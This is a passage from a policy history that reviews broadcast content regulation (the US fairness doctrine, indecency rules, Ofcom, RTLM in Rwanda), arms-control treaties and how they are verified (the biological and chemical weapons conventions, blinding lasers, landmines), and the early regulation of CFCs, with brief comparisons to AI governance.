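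The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) found that the fairness doctrine discouraged the debate it was supposed to encourage. A station could meet its duty to cover controversial issues with very little material, and anything more exposed it to claims under its duty to air opposing views. Much of the evidence was testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in the outcome. The FCC also concluded that cable television had eased the shortage of channels, as the Pew Research Center recounts. After President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, the FCC abolished it in August 1987.

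An appeals court upheld the abolition of the fairness doctrine in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional, and in 2000 it ordered the FCC to drop the personal attack rule as well (Magarian, 2012). The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

### Radio after the doctrine

If the doctrine had kept stations away from controversy, they should have aired more of it after 1987. Hazlett and Sosa tested this with an industry yearbook that lists every format a station broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. They grouped the formats into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religion, foreign-language and mixed programming, and tracked each group's share from 1975 to 1995. They published the statistical analysis in 1997 and summarised it in their later article. AM is the older radio band and has poorer sound than FM.

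| Share of formats | AM, 1975 | AM, 1995 | FM, 1975 | FM, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 90.8% | 51.7% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Information | 4.3% | 27.6% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

Almost all of the increase in information formats on AM radio came after the Fairness Doctrine ended in 1987. These formats had about 6.7 per cent of the AM total that year and four times that share in 1995. The change in trend was statistically significant. In 1981 the FCC had also dropped its guideline that AM stations devote 8 per cent of their programming to non-entertainment content, but this had little effect.

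These figures contradict the fear that stations would abandon public affairs once nobody made them cover it. They are weaker evidence that the doctrine had been holding such programmes back. The doctrine ended for every station at once, so no stations remained under it for comparison. AM radio also had other reasons to change. FM had overtaken it in audience in 1979 because music sounds better on FM, and AM stations needed something else to offer. Cheap satellite links let small stations carry national talk shows, and the conservative host Rush Limbaugh began his in August 1988. The doctrine had applied to both bands, yet FM changed much less. Hazlett and Sosa explain this by AM's advantage in talk, which is plausible but makes the end of the doctrine at most one cause among several.

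The number of talk stations also doesn't measure whether listeners heard contrasting views, which was half of the doctrine's purpose. A station that broadcasts one party's opinions all day counts as a provider of information, and much of the new talk radio was openly partisan.

### Cigarettes and indecency

In 1967, acting on a complaint from a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, the FCC ruled that the Fairness Doctrine required stations carrying cigarette advertisements to give time to the case against smoking as well. Stations began to broadcast anti-smoking messages free of charge. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971, and the courts upheld the ban.

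Once the cigarette advertisements had gone, stations no longer had to balance them, and most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared too. American cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 per cent between 1967 and 1970, then rose by about 4 per cent by 1973. Other things changed in those years, so the reversal doesn't prove that the ban backfired. But tobacco companies could still reach smokers by moving their advertising to magazines and billboards, which needed no licence.

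The indecency rules are justified by how broadcasts reach listeners, rather than by scarcity. At about two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973, a New York station, WBAI, played a monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeated seven words that he said nobody could use on the air. One man complained that he had heard it in his car with his son. The FCC did not fine the station, but put a ruling on the station's file that could count against it later. In *FCC v. Pacifica* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's ruling by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that broadcasts enter the home without warning and that children too young to read can hear them. The Court's decision depended on the time of day, which is why the FCC's ban on indecency does not apply late at night.

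For 25 years the FCC acted only on repeated or deliberate use of such words. In March 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at an awards ceremony, it announced that a single expletive could be indecent. It also fined CBS stations $550,000 because a singer's breast had appeared for a moment in that February's Super Bowl broadcast. Complaints rose from 111 in 2000 to about 1.4 million in 2004, largely because campaign groups organised them. In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold, to $325,000 for each violation.

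Courts overturned many of the fines. An appeal court threw out the one for the Super Bowl. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox for two brief expletives, and fines of about $1.24 million on ABC stations for seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. It did so because the FCC had tightened its policy after those programmes aired, and broadcasters must have fair notice of a rule before they can be punished for breaking it. By then the FCC had spent eight years defending such penalties. The Court did not decide whether the policy violated free speech, so *Pacifica* still stands.

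### The British code

Britain kept a duty of fairness and enforces it through a regulator with wider powers. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting and telecommunications, to publish and enforce a code of standards. The Broadcasting Code includes rules on harm and offence, crime, privacy, elections and the protection of children. Under its best-known rule, the watershed, material unsuitable for children may not be shown on television between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m. News must be accurate and impartial, and so must other programmes on matters of political controversy. The code requires "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality suited to the subject and the kind of programme, so a channel need not give every side equal time.

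Ofcom can order a channel to broadcast its findings, impose a fine of £250,000 or 5 per cent of revenue, whichever is greater, and shorten, suspend or revoke most licences. Its powers do not depend on scarce frequencies, since satellite and cable channels need licences too, and the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters. British newspapers, like American ones, are outside the system.

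Ofcom has revoked the licences of several foreign state channels, including Iran's Press TV in 2012. In February 2021 it revoked the licence of CGTN, a Chinese news channel, because the company that held the licence did not control the programmes. Ofcom refused to transfer the licence to the organisation that controlled them, because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that organisation and British law bars political organisations from holding licences. Ofcom separately fined CGTN for biased coverage of the protests in Hong Kong and for airing a confession that a British prisoner said he had made under duress. China banned BBC World News a week after the revocation. CGTN resumed broadcasting in Britain later that year, because France had accepted responsibility for regulating it and a European treaty obliges Britain to allow channels regulated by other signatories.

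Ofcom revoked the licence of RT, the Russian state channel, on 18 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had fined RT £200,000 in 2019 for breaches of impartiality, and had 29 new investigations open. It concluded that RT's owner was not fit and proper to hold a licence, partly because a new Russian law made it a crime to depart from the government's account of the war. RT was already unavailable on British television because European Union sanctions had cut off the satellite services that carried it.

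### A treaty on propaganda

Governments had tried to deal with hostile foreign broadcasts by treaty long before this. The League of Nations sponsored the International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, which states signed at Geneva in 1936. Each party promised to stop transmissions from its territory that incited people elsewhere to revolt or to war, to prevent false news likely to damage international understanding, and to correct such news if it went out.

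The convention came into force in April 1938, but Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States never joined. It set up no body to monitor broadcasts and gave parties little recourse against an offender beyond negotiation and arbitration. During the Second World War, propaganda stations multiplied on both sides. The Soviet Union completed its ratification only in the early 1980s, and reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests. Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands withdrew at around the same time. The convention remains formally in force among some other states, but has had little visible effect on broadcasts.

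### Hate radio in Rwanda

The strongest argument for controlling broadcasts is that some get people killed. The standard example is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died. RTLM was the country's first licensed private broadcaster, according to Dissent's *Echoes of Violence*.

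In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much of the killing RTLM caused. Rwanda is very hilly, and a hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal. He used a computer model to predict reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same district, allowing for distance from the transmitter, altitude and terrain. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on which villages happened to have a hill in the way. Simply comparing places with and without reception would mislead, because RTLM's founders may have put its two transmitters where they expected support. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 432,000 for individual violence.

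The main equation relates the logarithm of the number prosecuted in a village to the share of the village with reception. The estimated coefficient was between 0.484 and 0.526, so going from no reception to full reception multiplies the number prosecuted by between e^0.484 and e^0.526, an increase of 62 to 69 per cent. A typical difference in reception between villages (one standard deviation) had an effect of 12 to 13 per cent, which is the more useful figure because few villages had close to full reception.

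Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres could receive RTLM. Overall, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Of these, 22,000 were militia members, including 16,000 attributed to the effect on neighbouring villages. As a check, he ran the same analysis for Radio Rwanda, the government station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. He found no effect, so radio reception in itself was probably not the cause.

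Other researchers have questioned the result. Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech organisation when he wrote *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening, since people in the region carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. He also fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict participation in the rest. For pairs of villages, the model correctly predicted which had more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent without.

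The point about listening is fair, but random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller than it was. The prediction test is not decisive either. Reception differed only modestly between most villages, so even a real effect of this size would barely improve the predictions.

For *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus surveyed 210 convicted and self-confessed killers in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and most said that someone had recruited them face to face. Straus also points out that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. He concluded that radio had a marginal but real influence, and maintained this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

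His survey and the 10 per cent estimate conflict less than they appear to. About 15 per cent of the prisoners said that radio had led them to attack. The survey could also miss indirect influence, because a man fetched by a neighbour who had heard RTLM could truthfully answer that radio had not led him to attack.

Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) raise a more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using new data on coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation, they found no significant link between RTLM's coverage and how many people took part. However, violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. The figure of 51,000 is therefore uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the station helped the killing to start in some places and directed attackers to particular victims in and around the capital.

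Rwanda's licensing system did not prevent any of this. Ferdinand Nahimana, one of RTLM's founders, had earlier run the agency that regulated the media, and President Habyarimana backed the station. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, warned RTLM about its broadcasts, and soldiers killed him on the first day of the genocide. American officials considered jamming the signal from an aircraft but decided against it, citing cost, legal objections and doubts that it would work. An international tribunal convicted Nahimana in 2003, nine years after the genocide.

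### Cable and the internet

Licensing stopped stations in the same area from drowning each other out, which was its original purpose. It also took cigarette advertisements off the air and kept most strong language out of daytime programmes. In Jackson it ended a segregationist's control of a television station, though only after a church challenged the regulator and a court overruled it. Licensing has a much worse record on fairness, because officials and parties could use the fairness rule against their critics.

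Even where the content rules worked, they covered only what licensed stations sent over the air. Cable channels use no public frequencies, and households choose to pay for them. Carlin performed his forbidden words on the cable channel HBO in 1977, a year before the Supreme Court ruled against the radio station that had played them. In 2000 the Court confirmed that restrictions on sexual material must pass a much stricter test for cable than for broadcasting.

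Congress tried to extend the indecency standard to the internet in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, with up to two years in prison for making indecent material available to children. According to Hazlett and Sosa, America Online, then the largest American internet provider, had already blocked the word "breast" in 1995, which shut out groups of women with breast cancer. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). It found that neither of its reasons for accepting broadcast rules applied to the internet, which had room for everyone who wanted to speak and where users seldom came across indecent material by accident. Another part of the Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, survived. Chatbots don't need a broadcast frequency either, so rules for them must be justified by something other than scarce frequencies.

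Audiences also moved away from broadcast television. In July 2022 broadcast stations had about 22 per cent of American television viewing, according to the ratings company Nielsen, less than cable or streaming. The FCC's indecency rules did not apply to the rest. Britain's licensing system had a similar limit. Revoking RT's licence did not affect its website or social media accounts, and the government had to use sanctions law in spring 2022 to make internet companies block them.

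## Weapons treaties with and without inspection, 1972 to 1997

Weapons stockpiles are harder to monitor than broadcasts, because outsiders cannot see what a state keeps in a locked store, while anyone with a radio can hear a station break a content rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided that problem by banning only the use of gas and germs. Between 1972 and 1997, states agreed on four more treaties against particular weapons, which differ most in who checks that the parties comply.

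| Treaty | What the parties give up | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making, holding and transferring germ and toxin weapons | No inspectors; a state can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons | A permanent inspectorate |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Using and transferring them | Nobody |
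| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Making, holding, transferring and using anti-personnel mines | The parties report on themselves, and campaigners monitor them |

### The Soviet germ programme

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Germs act slowly, and his advisers saw little use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. They are also hard to aim. A 1969 UN report, cited in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), found that an army could control airborne germs only as far as it could predict the weather.

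The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has no inspectors because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory and the United States was already giving up its biological weapons. Its parties may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful uses. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

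Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership began expanding its biological weapons programme. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Western scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues got into the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

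Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions, which vaccine research could hardly explain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme to the American government early in 1992 and ordered it closed in April. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party chief at the time. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had entered the Russian military laboratories. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive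 programme.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements and concluded from this history that a treaty cannot rely on states to report on themselves. Inspections might also have helped the complying side. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were still making germ weapons too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation.

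### The failed talks of 2001

In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol. The group decided by consensus, so any one state could block the result. In spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most sensitive laboratories and vaccine plants, accepted occasional visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches.

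On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He argued that it would not detect cheating and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. That December the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate. The review conference adjourned for a year, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The American objection was partly sound. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a small sample, in the same fermenters that make vaccines. Inspectors who visited a site every few years, and only if the state had chosen to declare it, would probably miss careful cheating.

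But inspectors with more power had recently found such a programme. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrient medium for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for roughly 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The medium had proved a usable control point, although it is not itself a weapon. However, no state has voluntarily accepted inspections of that kind.

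### The chemical ban, step by step

Chemical companies helped plan the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and let negotiators rehearse them at company plants. American drug and biotechnology companies, by contrast, opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. The chemical treaty opened for signature in January 1993, came into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it.

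Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres, is on none of the convention's lists because water companies and factories everywhere need it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody puts it in a bomb.

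Inspectors can't read intentions, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful uses | Trade with states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none; a state may hold at most one tonne in total | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Limited | Banned since April 2000 |
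| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

The parties can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, to Schedule 1.

A new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds and the factories that made them. It must also report each year on its chemical industry, including every plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical. The report must cover large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

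OPCW inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites to check what the state reported. They give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days for Schedule 3 plants. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, a state with N declared sites need not accept more than 3 + 0.05N inspections a year, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from its usual 241, with 130 of each year's 200 at plants that make unlisted chemicals.

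The limits on trade with non-parties gave companies a reason to support the treaty. During the US Senate debate, the main American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. Industry's support probably helped, though senior military officers also backed the treaty.

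### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. To find hidden factories, parties rely on challenge inspections, in which one party asks the OPCW to search a place in another party's territory. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours after a request to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so the accused state and its friends can rarely block an inspection alone. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must normally bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site.

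The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The state can cover equipment, switch off computers and ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of searching them all. But it must let them inside within 108 hours of landing, and they then have up to 84 hours to search. Four and a half days could be enough to empty a small laboratory, though probably not to remove every chemical trace from a factory. Proposals to inspect AI data centres raise the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

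As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred less formal missions, which the organisation has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used a milder procedure in the same article of the treaty to seek clarification through the Executive Council. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that Russia replied eight days later and that France wrote again in May.

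A state has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal how its spies found the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim it has been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. Every year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) considered using the procedure after chemical attacks in Syria and called it uncharted territory.

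The inspectors might also struggle to arrive on time. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named the airport or border crossing where a team should enter, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. Only 51 had given permanent clearance for unscheduled flights. Inspectors normally leave after seven years, so the OPCW keeps losing people who know how to run such a mission.

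American broadcasters occasionally saw the FCC take away a licence, but no challenge inspection has ever been carried out under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may have deterred some states from building secret factories, but there is no known example.

### Destroying the stockpiles

The treaty has worked much better for weapons that states declared. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of it. Each state had to submit a destruction plan, destroy its stock under OPCW supervision and pay for both the destruction and the checks. *Information About the Convention*, published by NACWC, the Indian authority for the treaty, gives the deadline as ten years after the treaty came into force, with one possible extension.

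Albania, which had 16 tonnes of chemical weapons, was the first country to finish destroying its stockpile, in 2007. Russia and the United States both missed the extended deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and costly, and residents near the American sites fought plans for incinerators. The other parties responded to the delays by asking for more reports and visits rather than punishing the two countries. That seems sensible in hindsight, since both finished.

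The Chemical Weapons Convention was only partly responsible for the destruction of these weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, when the army wanted to replace it with newer chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. But the convention banned replacements and reduced the permitted stock to zero, and its inspections let other countries confirm that the weapons had been destroyed.

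They could confirm this only for declared weapons. According to OPCW (2026), inspectors were still examining undeclared items at a Syrian military base in January 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the treaty, and some of those items could count as chemical weapons.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes from long range. The United States had a rifle-mounted version, and a Chinese company offered one for sale at arms fairs in 1995. Sweden, the Red Cross and later Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. The American government dropped its opposition in September 1995, and in October states adopted the ban as a protocol in Vienna.

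States added the laser protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention that sets general duties and procedures and to which states add binding limits in later protocols. The protocol defines the forbidden weapon very narrowly, as a laser designed to permanently blind people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses. Blindness means a loss of sight in both eyes, to below 20/200, that doctors cannot correct. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what a healthy eye sees at 200 feet.

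The definition leaves out lasers that temporarily dazzle people, measure distances, guide bombs or destroy a tank's sensors. The protocol also permits blindness as a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against a gunner's telescopic sight. It bans use and transfer but does not mention production or possession.

The protocol avoids the loophole that the word "sole" left in the 1899 gas declaration, because it covers a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. But an army can still deny that it designed a laser to blind, and no inspector has a right to examine the weapon.

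Scharre and Lamberth say the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, partly because it is clear. Their summary of work by two legal scholars suggests other reasons. Sean Watts found that states resist bans on weapons that are effective and already widely used, and on weapons whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat. Rebecca Crootof found that bans succeed more often when they are narrow and when armies have other ways to do the same job. Blinding lasers fit both accounts closely. No army depended on them, doctors could do little for the victims, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead.

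Bruun, who works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that states working under this convention have mostly banned outright only weapons in which they had no military interest, and she gives blinding lasers as an example. This is slightly overstated, since two major powers had developed such lasers, but their interest was weak enough for a campaign to overcome.

Human Rights Watch draws a more hopeful lesson for AI weapons from the ban on blinding laser weapons, because it did not stop surgeons or armies from using lasers for other purposes. The example shows that states can ban one use of a dual-use technology and still allow others. It offers little evidence about whether they would do so for a weapon that gave one side a large advantage.

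### The landmine treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, and it can remain live for decades after a war. In 1995 and 1996 the parties to the convention on conventional weapons tried to tighten their existing rules on mines. Because they decided by consensus, they could go no further than the most reluctant military power would accept. They agreed that anti-personnel mines must be detectable, and that those outside marked and guarded areas must destroy or deactivate themselves after a time.

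Campaigners and some governments wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 Canada held a conference of sympathetic states in Ottawa. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Austria wrote a draft, and governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

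In the 1997 negotiations on a landmine ban, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and the right to withdraw during a war. The other delegations refused, and the United States stayed out, as did Russia and China. In December, 122 states signed. If the supporters had insisted on including the great powers, they would probably have had no ban or one with large exceptions.

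The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The treaty has no standing inspectors. Parties publish yearly reports, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines compares these with its own research in an annual review, *Landmine Monitor*.

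According to Landmine Monitor (2025), 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. Two parties, Greece and Ukraine, missed their deadlines by many years and still held mines. Clearance has been slower. Of the 32 countries with a deadline still to meet, 26 had been working towards it for 20 years or more. The treaty had 162 parties in late 2026, after five European states near Russia had withdrawn.

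Human Rights Watch argues that a clear ban creates a stigma that influences even states outside the treaty. For about fifteen years, some evidence supported this. Landmine Monitor (2014) found that perhaps only four countries were still making anti-personnel mines, and it removed the United States from its list of producers after American policy changed. In 2024 the United States announced it would send such mines to Ukraine. The 2025 edition lists twelve states that make the mines or reserve the right to, including China, India and Russia.

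Annual deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives give a rough idea of the treaty's effect. The figures up to 2011 come from Article 36's *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves* (2012), and later figures come from *Landmine Monitor* and press reports about the *Monitor*.

| Year | Recorded deaths and injuries |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,807 |
| 2003 | 6,499 |
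| 2007 | 5,489 |
| 2011 | 4,286 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2018 | 6,897 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Recorded casualties fell by 62 per cent between 1999 and 2013, then doubled. The early fall may have been larger than recorded, since recording improved over the same years (Landmine Monitor, 2013). Clearance and the destruction of stocks must have prevented many injuries. But long wars in heavily mined countries such as Angola also ended then, so casualties would have fallen somewhat even without a treaty.

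The later rise is just as hard to attribute. Swissinfo (2019) reported that more than half of the casualties in 2018 came from improvised mines, most of which are made by armed groups that never joined the treaty. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total but three times as many as in 2020. Half of all casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and neither country belongs to the treaty. The treaty seems to have greatly reduced the supply of mines from its members but to have had little effect on the wars that now cause most of the casualties.

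### Reviewing weapons before they exist

Banning lasers and mines one at a time took years of campaigning. States had already accepted a more general duty in 1977, in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of war must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

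Government lawyers usually begin by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether its normal use would cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider how the army expects to use the weapon, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A review may end in approval, rejection or conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns.

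More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but estimates of how many systematically review weapons generally range from about a dozen to twenty. Many countries buy their weapons abroad and rely on the seller's assurances, although the duty to review applies to buyers too. Sweden and the United States set up reviews in 1974, before the protocol existed, and the United States has continued them without joining it.

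Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons and does not have to show anyone the result. The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon. In 1988 the US Army's lawyers found it lawful to use lasers against enemy soldiers, reasoning that an army allowed to kill a soldier is also allowed to blind him.

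## From a hypothesis about CFCs to a binding treaty, 1974 to 1990

CFCs seemed harmless, whereas the harm from gas and landmines was obvious before states banned them. Chemists first made CFCs in 1928 as refrigerator coolants. Because they hardly react with anything, companies later used them in spray cans, car air conditioners, plastic foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. Demand grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975. Governments had to decide whether to limit CFCs before anyone had measured any damage from them.

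### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1973 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, began to work out what eventually happens to CFCs. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, retraced their reasoning. Nothing near the ground destroys these gases. Rain barely dissolves them, ordinary sunlight passes through them, and they don't react with the compounds that break down most other pollutants. They drift for decades until some of them reach a height of about 30 kilometres, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow:

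Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule (O₃) and one loose oxygen atom (O) into ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. Other reactions bind it in more stable compounds, but usually only for a while. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total.

Molina and Rowland published the hypothesis in June 1974. If emissions stay constant, a gas builds up until the amount destroyed each year equals the amount released, so the eventual stock is yearly emissions multiplied by the gas's average lifetime. The air then held about five years' worth of CFC production, and they estimated that the molecules last 40 to 150 years. Constant production would therefore raise the concentration to roughly 10 to 30 times its 1974 level. They calculated that this would eventually destroy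 10 per cent or more of the ozone layer. Because the gases take years to rise, the damage would keep growing for some time after production stopped. They called for a worldwide ban.

In 1975 two research groups sampled the stratosphere with balloons and found concentrations of one common CFC that closely matched the prediction. This showed that the gases reached the stratosphere and broke up there, but not that the ozone layer was thinning. In 1985 statistical studies of the northern hemisphere still found no significant loss of total ozone.

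### The spray-can ban

In 1972, before anyone suspected chlorine of damaging ozone, the largest CFC manufacturer, the American company DuPont, invited its competitors to study where the gases went. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out.

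The industry became much less open-minded once its sales were at risk. A DuPont spokesman called the evidence speculative and warned of massive economic disruption in an $8 billion industry with some 200,000 workers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements to question the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. But DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

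In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology. A month later federal agencies proposed to phase out CFCs in spray cans anyway, and in March 1978 they ordered the phase-out, with exemptions for essential uses. EPA (1993), a US Environmental Protection Agency rule, says the ban cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 per cent and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half.

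The ban was only partly responsible for that. According to figures in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. Emissions had therefore fallen by about 41 per cent before the ban took effect. Some consumers had boycotted the sprays, and companies such as SC Johnson had advertised that theirs contained no CFCs. Other propellants were also cheaper.

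Canada, Sweden and Norway banned CFC sprays too, but most of Europe did not, and other uses kept growing. In 1979 the National Academy raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5 per cent, and in 1980 the EPA announced plans to freeze all CFC production. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the academy lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The Reagan administration dropped the plan for a freeze.

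### A convention with no limits in it

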